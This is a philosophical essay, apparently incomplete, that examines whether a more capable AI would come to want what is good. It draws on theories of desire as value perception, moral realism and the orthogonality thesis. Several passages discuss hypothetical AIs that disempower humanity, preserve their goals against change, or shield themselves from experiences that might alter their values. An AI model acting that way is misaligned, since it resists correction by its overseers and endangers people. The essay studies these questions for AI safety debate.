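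It is hard to see how goodness could cause anything if physical causes already explain what people do. According to Chappell, Oddie adapts Stephen Yablo's idea about minds. Some properties are specific versions of others, as scarlet is of red. A driver stops because the traffic light is red, and she would also have stopped for a slightly different red. It would be odd to say that the redness made no difference just because the light was also an exact shade. Yablo proposed that a thought about cream cheese might stand to a brain state as red stands to scarlet, so that one being a cause need not rule out the other. If goodness is related in this way to its instances, such as the relief of a child's pain, it could move people through the relief's ordinary physical effects.

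This would remove one objection to the idea that goodness causes desires, but it isn't evidence for that idea. We can test whether redness makes drivers stop by changing the shade of red and then changing the colour. To test goodness the same way, we would have to vary how good something was while keeping its other attractions fixed, but people don't agree on how good things are.

Other realists don't rely on the causal claim. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane, 2026) discusses a recent book in which Timothy Williamson argues that people often state truths about value that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that they know many of them. Williamson thinks this realism requires little extra commitment, because it follows from his general views about reality and knowledge. Clarke-Doane agrees that it requires no more than realism about other high-level properties. But a machine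 could know all these truths about value and still want something other than what is good. Oddie's realism is more ambitious, because it connects what is good to what a creature wants.

### Telling real properties from arbitrary ones

If goodness has effects, it needs to be a real property, not just a word that people apply to assorted things. Oddie proposes a test called convexity, which Chappell explains in his review. The test uses a space of all possible cases, with similar cases close together. A concept picks out a real property only if, whenever it applies to two cases, it also applies to every case on the line between them.

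Suppose fines of £50 and £100 would both be just punishments for the same offence. If justice is a real property, every fine between them should also be just, which seems right. Now call a fine "odd-sized" if it is under £20 or over £500. Fines of £10 and £600 are both odd-sized, but a fine of £100 lies between them and isn't, so being odd-sized is not a real property by Oddie's test.

Chappell doubts that the idea of a similarity space makes sense, but his main complaint is that almost every concept passes the test. Nearly any concept will apply to some pair of similar cases and to everything between them. Fines of £10 and £15 are both odd-sized, for instance, and so is every fine in between. Oddie could reply that one failing pair is enough to disqualify a concept. Chappell's other objection, that there are too many lines of similarity to choose from, is harder to answer. If we compare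 fines by how rarely courts impose them, £10 and £600 may be neighbours. Chappell also considers whether the test conflicts with moral particularism, which denies that general principles settle what is right, and decides that the test is too permissive to conflict with much. He suggests that it might at best measure degrees of being a property, according to how many regions a concept covers and how large they are.

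Even a stricter test would not settle what is good. The property of containing more than a trillion paperclips would pass, because a world halfway between one with two trillion paperclips and one with three trillion also has more than a trillion. A machine that tracked this property perfectly would be responding to something real that isn't value.

### How reliable desire must be

According to a note in Oddie's chapter, Stampe thinks that desires must be at least fairly reliable indicators of goodness to count as perceptions. This is a natural requirement, because if what a person seemed to see had nothing to do with her surroundings, we would say she was dreaming rather than seeing badly.

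The requirement creates a dilemma when applied to machines. Suppose first that Stampe is right, and that a company trains a machine so badly that what attracts it has little to do with what is good. Then the machine doesn't perceive value, and since Stampe defines desire as a kind of perception, it doesn't have desires in his sense either. It may still pursue paperclips with great skill, but his theory doesn't apply to the state that makes it do so. Nobody could then argue that the machine will perceive value better as it becomes more capable, because it doesn't perceive value at all.

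If instead reliability is not required, the machine's wants can be genuine value appearances wherever they came from, as Radiowoman's are on Oddie's account. But then the fact that they are appearances gives us no reason to expect them to be accurate. They might all be illusions, and they might persist however much the machine learned, as the Müller-Lyer illusion persists for people who know the lines are equal.

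Oddie is closer to the second position. He says that desires are always value appearances and that they are perceptions of value "under the right conditions". This avoids the strange result that Radiowoman wants nothing, but any hope that machines would perceive what is good then depends on whether those conditions hold for them.

Stampe requires only fair reliability, and it isn't obvious whose reliability matters, so there is some room between the two positions. Human eyesight is good enough in general that a person with very poor eyes still counts as seeing. If human desires are generally a fair guide to value, a person with terrible desires might still count as perceiving value, though badly. A new kind of machine wouldn't belong to a group already known to be reliable, so its reliability would have to come from its own training. Even a machine that met Stampe's condition could be dangerous,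 because it might be right about most things and wrong about something that matters enormously.

Friedrich, who also has a chapter in the collection, thinks desires can't be inaccurate in this way. If someone seems to see an elephant in the room and there isn't one, her perception has failed. But if she wants flowers on her grave, and flowers on a grave are neither good nor bad, Friedrich thinks nothing is wrong with her desire. If we press her, she can shrug and say this is what she wants. If he is right, desires are neither reliable nor unreliable guides to value, and it makes no sense to hope that a capable machine would have more accurate ones.

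A realist could answer that flowers on a grave have some value, perhaps because of the affection they express. Or she could say that the desire is an illusion, but one too harmless to need correcting. Indifference to the desire's accuracy would be much less convincing if the woman wanted strangers to suffer. Friedrich could reply that we would then be objecting to the desire's cruelty, not its inaccuracy.

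### Different views of the same value

Two people can see the same things differently and both be accurate. In *Thinking Globally, Acting Locally*, Oddie (2014) imagines two objects of the same size. Dom stands nearer to one and Eric nearer to the other, so each sees a different object as larger, and neither is misperceiving. Oddie thinks that desires should also depend on where a person stands. Suppose your daughter and a stranger are in equally terrible pain and there is only one dose of morphine. He thinks it is fitting to prefer that your daughter gets it because she is closer to you in what he calls value space. On his view, you still shouldn't believe that her pain is worse or be indifferent to the stranger's.

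The appeal to perspective helps realists with an old problem. If value is the same for everyone and desires are perceptions of it, then when two people want different things, it seems that one of them must be wrong. Chappell, who criticizes much else in Oddie's theory, calls the appeal "rich and promising".

Oddie admits that the idea of distance in value space is "somewhat metaphorical". We can measure how far away a physical object is without asking how large it looks. But if the only evidence that a daughter is closer than a stranger is that her parent cares about her more, then closeness doesn't explain the caring. Without an independent measure of distance, we could attribute any disagreement to perspective, including a disagreement with the paperclip maker.

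He therefore offers another explanation that doesn't depend on distance. He imagines Erin, who grew up beside wetlands and loves the egrets there. She leaves her job at a hedge fund to save the wetlands from developers. Ten thousand miles away, Tammy works harder at selling property so she can give money to protect the takahe, a rare New Zealand bird. Even if saving the takahe would do more for the world, it seems wrong to say that Erin ought to go back to the hedge fund and send her earnings to New Zealand.

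Oddie suggests that people want properties, or ways of being, and that these are what have value. Two skiers who both want to win the gold medal want the same thing, although only one can have it. He combines this with a theory, also held by Leibniz and Robert Nozick, that a thing's value depends on its richness, which is roughly how much complexity it unites into a whole. Saving a place one has known since childhood is richer than paying someone else to save a place. Erin can save the wetlands in this richer way, and Tammy can't. So the two women could agree about the value of every option and still act differently, because they have different options. But Oddie thinks that if the takahe's habitat were rich enough by comparison, Erin's ties to the wetlands would not justify her preference.

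In another of Oddie's examples, an asteroid is about to destroy either your planet or another inhabited planet that is slightly richer. You and your counterpart on the other planet want the same property, that of surviving with the people you love, but you can't both have it. Oddie thinks both of you are responding accurately to value.

So even if capable minds saw value perfectly, they might converge only in their beliefs about value, as Dom and Eric can agree that the objects are the same size. Their desires could still differ, and like the people on the two planets, they might have to fight over what they agreed was good. A machine might perceive human suffering accurately, yet from such a distance that the suffering mattered much less to it than its own projects.

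Perspective can make a distant house look small, but it can't make an empty field look as if it has a house in it. Similarly, if paperclips have no value in themselves, they wouldn't accurately appear good from anywhere in value space. So perspective might excuse a machine for caring more about its own affairs than about ours, but not for caring only about paperclips.

### Values open only to a trained sensibility

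John McDowell and others hold that values are real but that only people with a suitable sensibility, usually one formed by their upbringing, can see them. *The Authority of Affect* (Johnston, 2001) develops a view of this kind for values such as beauty, charm and disgustingness. Johnston means very specific forms of these, such as the charm of one particular person, which we usually have no words for. He thinks we have to be moved by a particular charm to know what it is, just as we have to see cherry red before we can know much about it. People without the right feelings are "aspect-blind", and the world looks more neutral to them than it really is. Reasoning can use judgements about these values, but it can't produce those judgements.

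Johnston noticed something like this when he became chair of his department and had to read many letters of recommendation. Formulaic praise didn't convince him, because it left out the details that only a real admirer would have noticed.

Johnston's opponents, the projectivists, think that we project our feelings onto a world that has no value in it. One of their arguments is that different creatures are attracted to very different things, so their feelings can't all be detecting value. Johnston replies that an environment may contain many values, and that each kind of animal may be able to detect some of them. For example, vultures may be "on to something" in a rotting carcass that we are unable to appreciate.

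He also argues that explaining away all value at once is harder than it looks. On one Freudian explanation, a man thinks his lover is wonderful because he finds her sexually attractive, feels that mere lust is forbidden, and resolves the conflict by idealising her. This may show that she isn't as wonderful as he thinks, but it assumes that she really is attractive. Johnston admits that such points don't refute projectivism, but they make it less plausible to treat some illusions of value as evidence that all value is an illusion.

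If Johnston is right, intelligence alone would not let a machine perceive the values he describes. It could read everything anyone has written about charm and still be aspect-blind if nothing ever charmed it. But a machine with an unusual sensibility might, like the vultures, detect values that human beings can't. This makes it harder to dismiss a machine that claimed to find paperclips beautiful in a way we can't appreciate. Realists who take this view need a way to tell an unfamiliar sensibility from a faulty one. They can't just say that the right sensibility is the one that detects the values that are really there, because the two sides would be arguing about which values those are.

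### Whether value has any channel into minds

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that real value could influence a mind. He is criticizing non-naturalist realism, the view that goodness lies outside the natural world. He thinks its defenders have to choose between two accounts. In the first, goodness has no influence on nature. Our moral intuitions then come entirely from nature, so we have no reason to think they match what is really good, and we are no better placed to know it than the paperclip maker is.

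In the other story, goodness influences minds through a "special conduit" connected with reason. This would explain how we could know about goodness, but Carlsmith finds it less scientifically respectable. It also seems to imply that aliens and machines would come to agree with us about morality once we are all intelligent enough, just as we expect them to agree with us about mathematics.

Carlsmith notes that few realists conclude that designers could skip the training and let a machine reason its way to goodness. Some say instead that the machine will know what is good but may not care, like the demons who know God and rebel. Carlsmith thinks this view requires a very fine distinction, because goodness must influence a mind's beliefs enough to give it knowledge without influencing its motives enough to make it good.

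Oddie's realism resembles the second story, except that value acts on desires rather than on reasoning. So a creature that perceives value can't be like the demons, but one that only has beliefs about value can. Intelligence doesn't guarantee access to value, because a machine might reason superbly and still have no way for value to act on its desires, much as a brilliant physicist might be blind.

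Carlsmith's point about predictions also applies to Oddie's view. If goodness causes desires, we should expect creatures with very different origins to want some of the same things, after allowing for differences in perspective. Humans and many other animals want to avoid pain, but natural selection could explain that whether or not pain is bad.

In *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* (2026), Łukasz Stafiniak and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, propose that facts about what we ought to do are facts about what it is to be one being with a point of view among others. A mind that understood itself in this way could discover these facts by reflection, as it discovers mathematical truths, without anything reaching it from outside nature. They don't expect every powerful machine to manage this, since one that only optimises may not have a point of view. Their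 proposal might explain how a mind could learn such facts, but it is less clear why learning them would make the mind care about anyone else, since a torturer can understand his victim's point of view very well and may use that understanding to torture him more effectively.

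## The argument that a more capable mind would want what is good

Someone who accepts Oddie's theory of desire and his realism about value could argue as follows about an AI:

1. The AI has desires.
2. To desire something is for it to appear good.
3. Some things really are good or bad, and a mind can perceive this.
4. The more capable the AI becomes, the more closely how good things appear to it matches how good they are.
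5. The AI does what appears best to it.

Therefore, a sufficiently capable AI will want what is good and act accordingly.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. Stampe and Oddie accept premise 2. Oddie also defends premise 3, and adds that goodness itself causes desires. But neither philosopher's theory implies premise 4, since a theory of what desires are doesn't determine which minds have accurate ones. People who worry about AI often take premises 1 and 5 for granted, because they expect it to have goals and act on them.

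Suppose the paperclip maker satisfies all five premises. It wants paperclips, so paperclips appear good to it. If they have no value in themselves, this appearance is an illusion. As the machine becomes more capable, the illusion fades, and other things, such as people's happiness, begin to appear good to it. Eventually it stops making paperclips because it no longer wants them, without anyone arguing with it or retraining it.

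Premise 4 is a claim about calibration, or how closely the apparent value of things matches their actual value. Calibration has to improve for every option the AI is choosing between. Suppose saving a town is worth 100 and appears so to the AI, while a warehouse full of paperclips is worth nothing but appears to be worth 500. The AI will choose the warehouse, even though it perceives the value of saving the town perfectly.

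### Necessarily good, good by default or good in the limit

How much the argument proves depends mostly on how strictly we read premise 4. On the strictest reading, no mind could be highly capable without perceiving value accurately, just as nobody could be a great chess player without seeing which pieces are under attack. A highly capable AI would then necessarily want what is good. This reading contradicts both the weak and the strong forms of the orthogonality thesis, because it implies that a superintelligent paperclip maker is impossible.

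On a looser reading, greater capability usually makes value appearances more accurate, though someone could still build a machine in which it didn't. A capable AI would then be good by default. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, since he claims only that intelligence and final goals could in principle be combined in almost any way. It is harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's strong form, in which a paperclip maker needs no special defect or blind spot, because on this reading it probably would need one.

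Dung observes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that if capable AI were good by default, this would undermine the usual arguments that AI could wipe out humanity. He has in mind Peter Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations develop together. Goodness by default is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, he notes, but conflicts with its spirit. Describing a possible paperclip maker is not enough to refute it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that arguments like Bostrom's establish only the very weak claim that logic and physics rule out almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation.

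Finally, an AI might come to want what is good only as its capability increased without limit. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, pictures all possible final goals as points in a space. An AI that revises its goal traces a path through this space, and he asks where such paths could end. They could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, or all at the same point if every sufficiently intelligent mind adopts the one true morality. There might also be a limited number of end points, some good and some terrible, in which case designers would need to give an AI a starting goal that leads to a good one.

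Goodness in the limit could mean that every possible mind gets closer to wanting what is good as it becomes more capable, or that beyond some level of capability every possible mind is close to wanting what is good. Only the second would contradict the orthogonality thesis. To see why the first would not, number the possible minds 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose that the distance between what a mind wants and what is good is its number divided by its capability. Every mind then gets closer to wanting what is good as it becomes more capable. But at a capability of 1,000, mind number 1,000,000 is still at a distance of 1,000, and at any higher capability some other mind is just as far away. So terrible goals remain possible at every level of capability.

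Even if a sufficiently capable mind would want what is good, the level of capability required might be too high to help us. A reader of the online essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* comments that an AI just capable enough to disempower humanity could still be very far from the limit of capability.

A machine that wanted what is good might also be bad for people. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) about what would follow if pleasure were the only good. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn all available matter into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains don't produce pleasure very efficiently, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggests that if designers could choose the machine's values, they might let it convert everything except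 the Milky Way. Dung thinks that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it.

### Arguments that go through belief

Several authors have argued from moral realism to the conclusion that a superintelligence would be good, but they mostly rely on what the machine would believe, not on what would appear good to it. Häggström describes a combination of three claims that would force a superintelligence to be moral:

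- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is must act in accordance with it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true. He remarks that it would make the universe beautifully benign, since the laws of nature that allow matter to become intelligent would also guarantee that intelligent beings strive for the good. Two years earlier, he had discussed moral realism in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and judged the criticisms of Bostrom's theory "far from conclusive".

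The claim about acting is much stronger than judgement internalism, which is itself controversial. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. We can't multiply these figures to find out how many favour both realism and internalism, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

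*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* makes a more modest argument. Intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, so if there are moral truths, they should tend to have true moral beliefs. Believing that something is wrong is a good reason not to do it and usually motivates people not to, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. The essay concedes that this argument does not refute Yudkowsky's weak form of the thesis and that other motives could outweigh the moral one.

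One problem is that each step describes only a tendency. Intelligence could make true moral beliefs somewhat more common, and true moral beliefs could make good behaviour somewhat more common, without making it likely that a superintelligence would be good. Also, an agent whose beliefs are more accurate overall can still be wrong about one subject. A realist might reply that a machine able to take over the world would have to know a lot of mathematics, and that if it can discover mathematical truths, which are also not part of the physical world, it would be odd if moral truths were the only ones it couldn't discover. But mathematicians can check each other's proofs, whereas a false moral view may be consistent, so careful reasoning alone might never expose it.

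*Against Coercion* also compares morality with mathematics, where humans, machines and extraterrestrials should all reach the same results. It claims only a "decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about moral values, because what those values are and how anyone discovers them are open questions. It holds that recognising an obligation doesn't compel anyone to fulfil it. A free agent can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, which is why we can blame it when it does. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's prediction that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will do what is right. If the AI is free to do wrong, the paper needs a further reason to expect that it won't.

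*The Superwisdom Thesis*, another online essay, makes the most confident of these arguments, concluding that a superintelligence will necessarily be beneficial. It argues that telling better from worse is part of intelligence, so a superintelligence would recognise what is objectively valuable and preserve it. This is closer to the perceptual argument because it treats recognising value as a basic ability rather than a result of reasoning.

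Many of the argument's examples of objective value are efficient shapes. Hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary, and a sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume. But we can know the efficient way to do something without knowing whether it is worth doing. Any good optimiser would discover these facts about shapes, and a paperclip maker could use them to reduce its packaging.

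The essay also proposes that things are valuable if they create or sustain complex systems, so turning the earth's living things into computers would destroy value. This is at least a claim about what is worth having, and it resembles the theory of richness that Oddie combines with his account of desire. But the facts about hexagons don't support the essay's claim. Yudkowsky's complaint about labels applies to the further claim that a machine with immense power and an arbitrary goal would not be a genuine superintelligence.

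### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung (2024) replies that understanding what is right need not motivate anyone to do it. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals but need not be independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers and still want only paperclips. It could also reconsider this goal, as Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say, but it would usually have no motive to change it. Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If he lost this desire, he might join the other side, which would be bad for his team, so wanting his team to win gives him a reason to keep wanting it.

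Häggström explains in the same way why a paperclip maker would keep its goal. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it needs a standard of comparison, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. In one exception he imagines, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find unless the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the paperclip maker obeys, the AI promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The paperclip maker accepts because changing its goal will lead to more paperclips.

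The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't simply realise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for that reason had never had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal had been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular. It assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which is what his opponents deny.

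People seem to change their final goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Alternatively, he argues from the way reinforcement learning works that a machine's final goals may be independent of its intelligence even if ours are not. The suggestion about basic drives is not very convincing, because people have fasted to death for a cause, and it would be strange to say that their only final goals were food and oxygen.

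Dung then asks whether, if judgement internalism is true, understanding what is good would lead to caring about it. He assumes the strong version, on which moral judgements always motivate. Many internalists hold only that they motivate people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

But even the strong version of internalism doesn't show that a more capable mind would want what is good. It is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what happens inside a mind when it learns that something is wrong. Internalists can admit that an amoralist might know enough to be an ethics professor, as long as they deny that her moral judgements are sincere. So if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips, internalists should conclude that its moral judgement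 wasn't sincere, which Dung says is "not comforting."

His reply also makes it less certain that a superintelligence would know what is right. The claim that it would seems safe if knowing what is right only means being able to give the correct answers. But if it also means making judgements that motivate, great intelligence is not enough to show that a superintelligence would have this knowledge.

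It is still natural to expect intelligence to bring good motives. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Intelligence may have helped the others see what was wrong with Nazism. But Einstein and many of the other scientists who left Germany were Jewish, and would have had strong reasons to oppose Hitler however intelligent they were.

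Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* tests how widespread this expectation is in nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one study, people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, whose intelligence rises from very low to superhuman. They were told to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They still expected the rise to improve moral competence, such as knowing moral norms, and, to a lesser extent, moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm. The effect on motivation was about twice as large for the machine as for Tom (1.07 standard deviations against 0.56).

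In the last study, participants also expected greater intelligence to make the machine both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett note that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. Their results help explain why arguments against the thesis are appealing, but the results are not evidence that those arguments are sound.

### Seeing what is good without having to care about it first

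Dung's point about understanding doesn't refute the perceptual argument. His machine knows that people's happiness is good, but it has no motive to act on this knowledge because doing so wouldn't produce more paperclips. If Stampe and Oddie are right, a machine that perceived the goodness of people's happiness would already want people to be happy. It wouldn't need another desire to make it care or have to decide to adopt a new goal. Similarly, a man who smells bread as he walks past a bakery wants some without first checking whether wanting it would serve his existing goals.

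Someone who doesn't want to be tempted by a bakery can cross the street before he reaches it. An AI that currently wants to make paperclips would have a similar reason to avoid anything it expected to make people's happiness appeal to it. So the argument that a machine would try to keep its goals still has some force. It shows that a machine might protect itself from coming to see value better, but not that it could see value better and remain unmoved. To protect itself, the machine would have to know in advance which experiences to avoid, and it might need some of them to deal with people at all.

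In exchange for this advantage, the perceptual argument loses the easiest evidence that a superintelligence would be good. We have ordinary reasons to expect such a machine to have true beliefs about ethics, since it could study and compare every written argument. But on Oddie's theory, such beliefs need not come with any desire, so they would not show that the machine perceived value.

Dung's amoralists are therefore a problem for the perceptual argument too. A strong internalist says that a machine that doesn't care isn't sincerely judging that killing is wrong. Oddie can say that it correctly judges this, but that killing doesn't appear bad to it. On either view, the machine's intelligence doesn't guarantee the state that would motivate it. Anyone defending premise 4 has to show that greater capability improves how things appear to the machine, as well as what it believes.

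Part of this argument is plausible. If McCormack is right, a machine that pictured the consequences of its actions more accurately would lose some of its mistaken desires, as the vegan stopped wanting marshmallows. But the vegan already found gelatine repulsive. Someone who doesn't mind it could learn that marshmallows contain it and still want them.

Premises 1 and 2 of the perceptual argument also require the AI's goals to be desires, in which things appear good to it. If a machine steers the world towards having more paperclips but nothing appears good to it, there is no illusion for greater capability to correct. Häggström's combination, by contrast, applies to any sufficiently intelligent agent that can learn what morality requires.

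### Does what appears best govern action?

Even if an AI perceived value accurately, it might not act on what it perceived. A smoker can find the idea of quitting much more attractive than the idea of another cigarette, and light one anyway. Premise 5 rules out this kind of failure for the AI.

The premise is nearly trivial if the strength of a desire is just how good its object appears, and if the AI always acts on its strongest desire. But we also call a desire strong when it has a lot of power over what someone does, and a desire may be strong in one sense but weak in the other, as the smoker's seems to be. Radioman, who turns on radios without wanting them on, is a more extreme case. A machine might make paperclips in the same way, even while it clearly sees that they are worthless and wishes it were doing something else.

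Bostrom gives several replies to the objection that a superintelligence might acquire beliefs that motivate it to be good. *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of his book, calls this the motivating belief objection. One reply is that even if beliefs can motivate, an agent could still pursue any goal if its standing desires were strong enough to override them. This reply works well against arguments that rely on belief, because an agent can believe that killing is wrong and still have an overwhelming desire for paperclips.

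Bostrom's appeal to a desire of overriding strength works less well against the perceptual argument. If the machine's desire for paperclips is a value appearance, then an overriding desire is a very large illusion, and according to premise 4 the illusion will shrink as the machine becomes more capable. Making the desire stronger wouldn't protect it, because its strength is the inaccurate part. Bostrom could say that the drive to make paperclips isn't an appearance, like Radioman's disposition to turn on radios. The drive would then be safe from correction, but only because the machine's behaviour didn't depend on what appeared good to it.

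Bostrom also suggests that a highly intelligent system might never acquire the beliefs that motivate. Applied to perception, this denies premise 4. He further suggests that someone might build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing like beliefs or desires. Premise 1 would be false of such a system. *Superintelligence 9* finds this hard to imagine, partly because it is so unclear what would count as something like a belief or a desire. The paper is inclined to accept some version of the motivating belief objection, but says that, given the risks, we should probably proceed for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

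Bostrom adds that there might be moral facts that move anyone who fully comprehends them, and that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty for comprehending them. *The domain of orthogonality* replies that lacking this faculty would restrict the goals the machine could pursue well. Turning the world into paperclips would provoke great resistance, so the machine would need to predict what people will do. People act partly on moral grounds, and the essay argues that the machine would therefore have to understand the moral truths behind their behaviour. If those truths motivate whoever understands them, the machine would stop harming people. The essay admits that the argument fails if the machine is so powerful that resistance doesn't matter, or if people don't notice what it is doing until it is too late.

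A more basic problem is that the machine needs to know what people think is right to predict what they will do, but it doesn't need to know whether they are correct. A historian, for example, can work out whom a witch-hunter would have accused without believing in witches.

Medieval theologians believed in demons, angels who had turned against God, so they had reason to think carefully about minds that are far more intelligent than ours and want what is evil. According to *Question 64 punishment of demons* (2012), which summarises part of Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas thought that angels know at once everything they can naturally know. Origen had argued that demons could turn back to God because they have free will, but Aquinas replied that their will is fixed on evil. On his view, human beings reach decisions gradually and can repent, but a demon does not decide gradually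 and will never learn anything new that might change its mind.

If Aquinas is right, a mind could reach the limit of its natural knowledge and stay evil. Its intellect would even prevent it from correcting a bad choice, because a mind that immediately understood everything it could would make no later discovery that might change its choice. The idea that an AI would eventually become good assumes that it keeps learning and that what it learns is relevant to its mistake.

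Aquinas also had to explain how an angel could choose badly. Human beings often do so because passion clouds their judgement, but an angel's intellect isn't subject to passion. In a passage that Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel* quotes, he says that an angel can still fail to consider something it should have, and so choose something that is right in itself but wrong in light of what it left out. On this explanation, the demons did what seemed best given what they had considered. Their evil still depended on a kind of error, so they don't refute premise 5. But they do count against premise 4, because a superior intellect didn't prevent the error.

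John Duns Scotus disagreed. According to *The Angelic Will*, he thought the will can sin even when the intellect makes no error and overlooks nothing, because a free choice doesn't always follow the intellect's final judgement about what to do. A demon that sinned in this way would be a counterexample to premise 5. Scotus also thought the demons could have repented after their first sins and that they became fixed in evil only because God decreed it.

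Nobody can test either account, but Scotus's at least seems coherent, which suggests that premise 5 is not true of every possible mind. *Against Coercion* has a similar view of freedom, so it too should allow that an AI could see what is best and do something else. An engineer might build a machine without this freedom, one that always takes the option it scores highest, but it would satisfy premise 5 only if the scores measured how good the options appeared to it. If they measured the expected number of paperclips, the machine could perceive value perfectly without this affecting what it did.

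## Whether an AI's goals are appearances of value

Radioman turns on radios without wanting them on, while Radiowoman turns them on because having them on seems good to her. An AI that fills warehouses with paperclips could resemble either of them. The argument that greater capability would correct the AI's goals depends on the AI having desires, and on Stampe's and Oddie's theory it has desires only if something appears good to it. Its behavior can't show which of the two it resembles, because Radioman and Radiowoman behave in exactly the same way.

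Stampe and Oddie developed their theory for people and animals, but it suggests what to look for inside a machine. An internal state is a good candidate for a value appearance if:

- it presents an option as good, and doesn't merely describe the option or trigger a response to it
- it is distinct from a belief that the option is good
- it can be accurate or inaccurate about how good the option is
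- it guides what the machine chooses
- it can persist when the machine believes that the option isn't good.

It is hardest to tell whether a state presents something as good. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* offers some help, since most of its conditions concern what a state does, even though its subject is experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin proposes that an evaluative state picks something out and motivates behaviour that treats it as good or bad. Someone who backs away from a rearing cobra, for example, is treating the cobra as bad. But a woman who turns left at a certain junction only because of past conditioning isn't treating the junction as good or bad. Butlin tentatively adds that an evaluative state feeds into further thinking and doesn't cause action directly.

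### Rewards and predictions of reward

Engineers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries things, a program scores the results, and training adjusts the system so that it does more of what scored well. The score is called the reward, but it isn't necessarily the machine's pleasure or what the machine wants.

Usually, though, the reward isn't a state of the machine. Butlin describes a simple network that processes an input and acts. The training program then uses the reward to adjust the network's internal settings. The reward comes too late to affect how the network processed that input. The network may act differently next time, but only because its settings have changed. The reward explains its behaviour as conditioning explains the woman's left turn, and she needn't see anything good about turning left.

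Some systems do receive their rewards as input. In algorithm distillation, a network takes as input a record of earlier observations, actions and rewards, and the rewards can affect what it does next. Butlin's argument therefore doesn't rule out that a reward could cause an evaluative state in such a network. But the number in the record is not itself that state, just as seeing on a scoreboard that you have lost ten points is not the same as minding the loss.

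Timothy Schroeder gives reward a more central role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A creature that could neither move nor feel could have desires in this sense, and perhaps a network in training could too. But the argument requires desires to be appearances of value, and on Schroeder's account they are not.

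A learned value function is a better candidate. This is a part of the system that estimates how much reward it can expect from a given situation onwards. The quantity it estimates is:

V(s) = E[Σ<sub>t</sub> γ<sup>t</sup> r<sub>t</sub>]

Here s is the situation, and r<sub>t</sub> is the reward the system receives t steps later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Σ adds up the discounted rewards for every step, and E averages that sum over the ways things might go, given how the system usually behaves.

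Suppose a machine has enough wire for three paperclips, makes one per step and gets a reward of 1 for each. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the rewards for all three add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. But half the time the machine jams after the first clip, and the total is only 1. The value of the situation is the average of the two totals, 1.855. If the machine's value function gives 2.5, that estimate is too high, and further training should bring it closer to 1.855.

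So a value function can be accurate or inaccurate only about reward. Even if paperclips are worthless, so that the machine's situation contains nothing good, 1.855 is still the correct estimate. If an engineer had set the reward at 100 per clip, the correct estimate would have been 185.5, although the clips would be no better.

Suppose a designer managed to make the reward equal to the goodness of each result. The value function would be much closer to a measure of goodness, but discounting would still distort it. With γ at 0.9, a benefit fifty steps away counts for about 0.5% as much as the same benefit now. Unless benefits matter less when they come later, the machine would badly underrate later ones.

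One might also object that a value function is just a belief about future rewards. Someone can predict what score the judges will give a dive without finding the dive good. But the machine uses its predictions to choose, so a high prediction plays part of the role that attraction plays in us. Butlin considers AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its value network rates positions that might arise later in the game, and these ratings make the program more or less likely to play the moves that lead to them. Butlin takes seriously the idea that the ratings are evaluations, because they feed into further processing.

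AlphaGo's value network can produce something like an illusion. It might rate a position highly even though a search through the next few moves shows that the position is lost. The program can then avoid the position, but the network will keep giving it the same rating until someone retrains it, much as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. However, the illusion is about who will win, and winning at Go needn't be good.

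Butlin is more doubtful about deep Q-networks, which estimate how much reward each available action will bring. These estimates are the result of evaluation, not an input to it, so he thinks they are more like feelings of motivation than like pleasure or pain. They could still be desires, since wanting tea also involves feeling motivated to get some. But if a state only pushed the machine towards an action, the machine would be more like Radioman than Radiowoman.

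### What a language model favours

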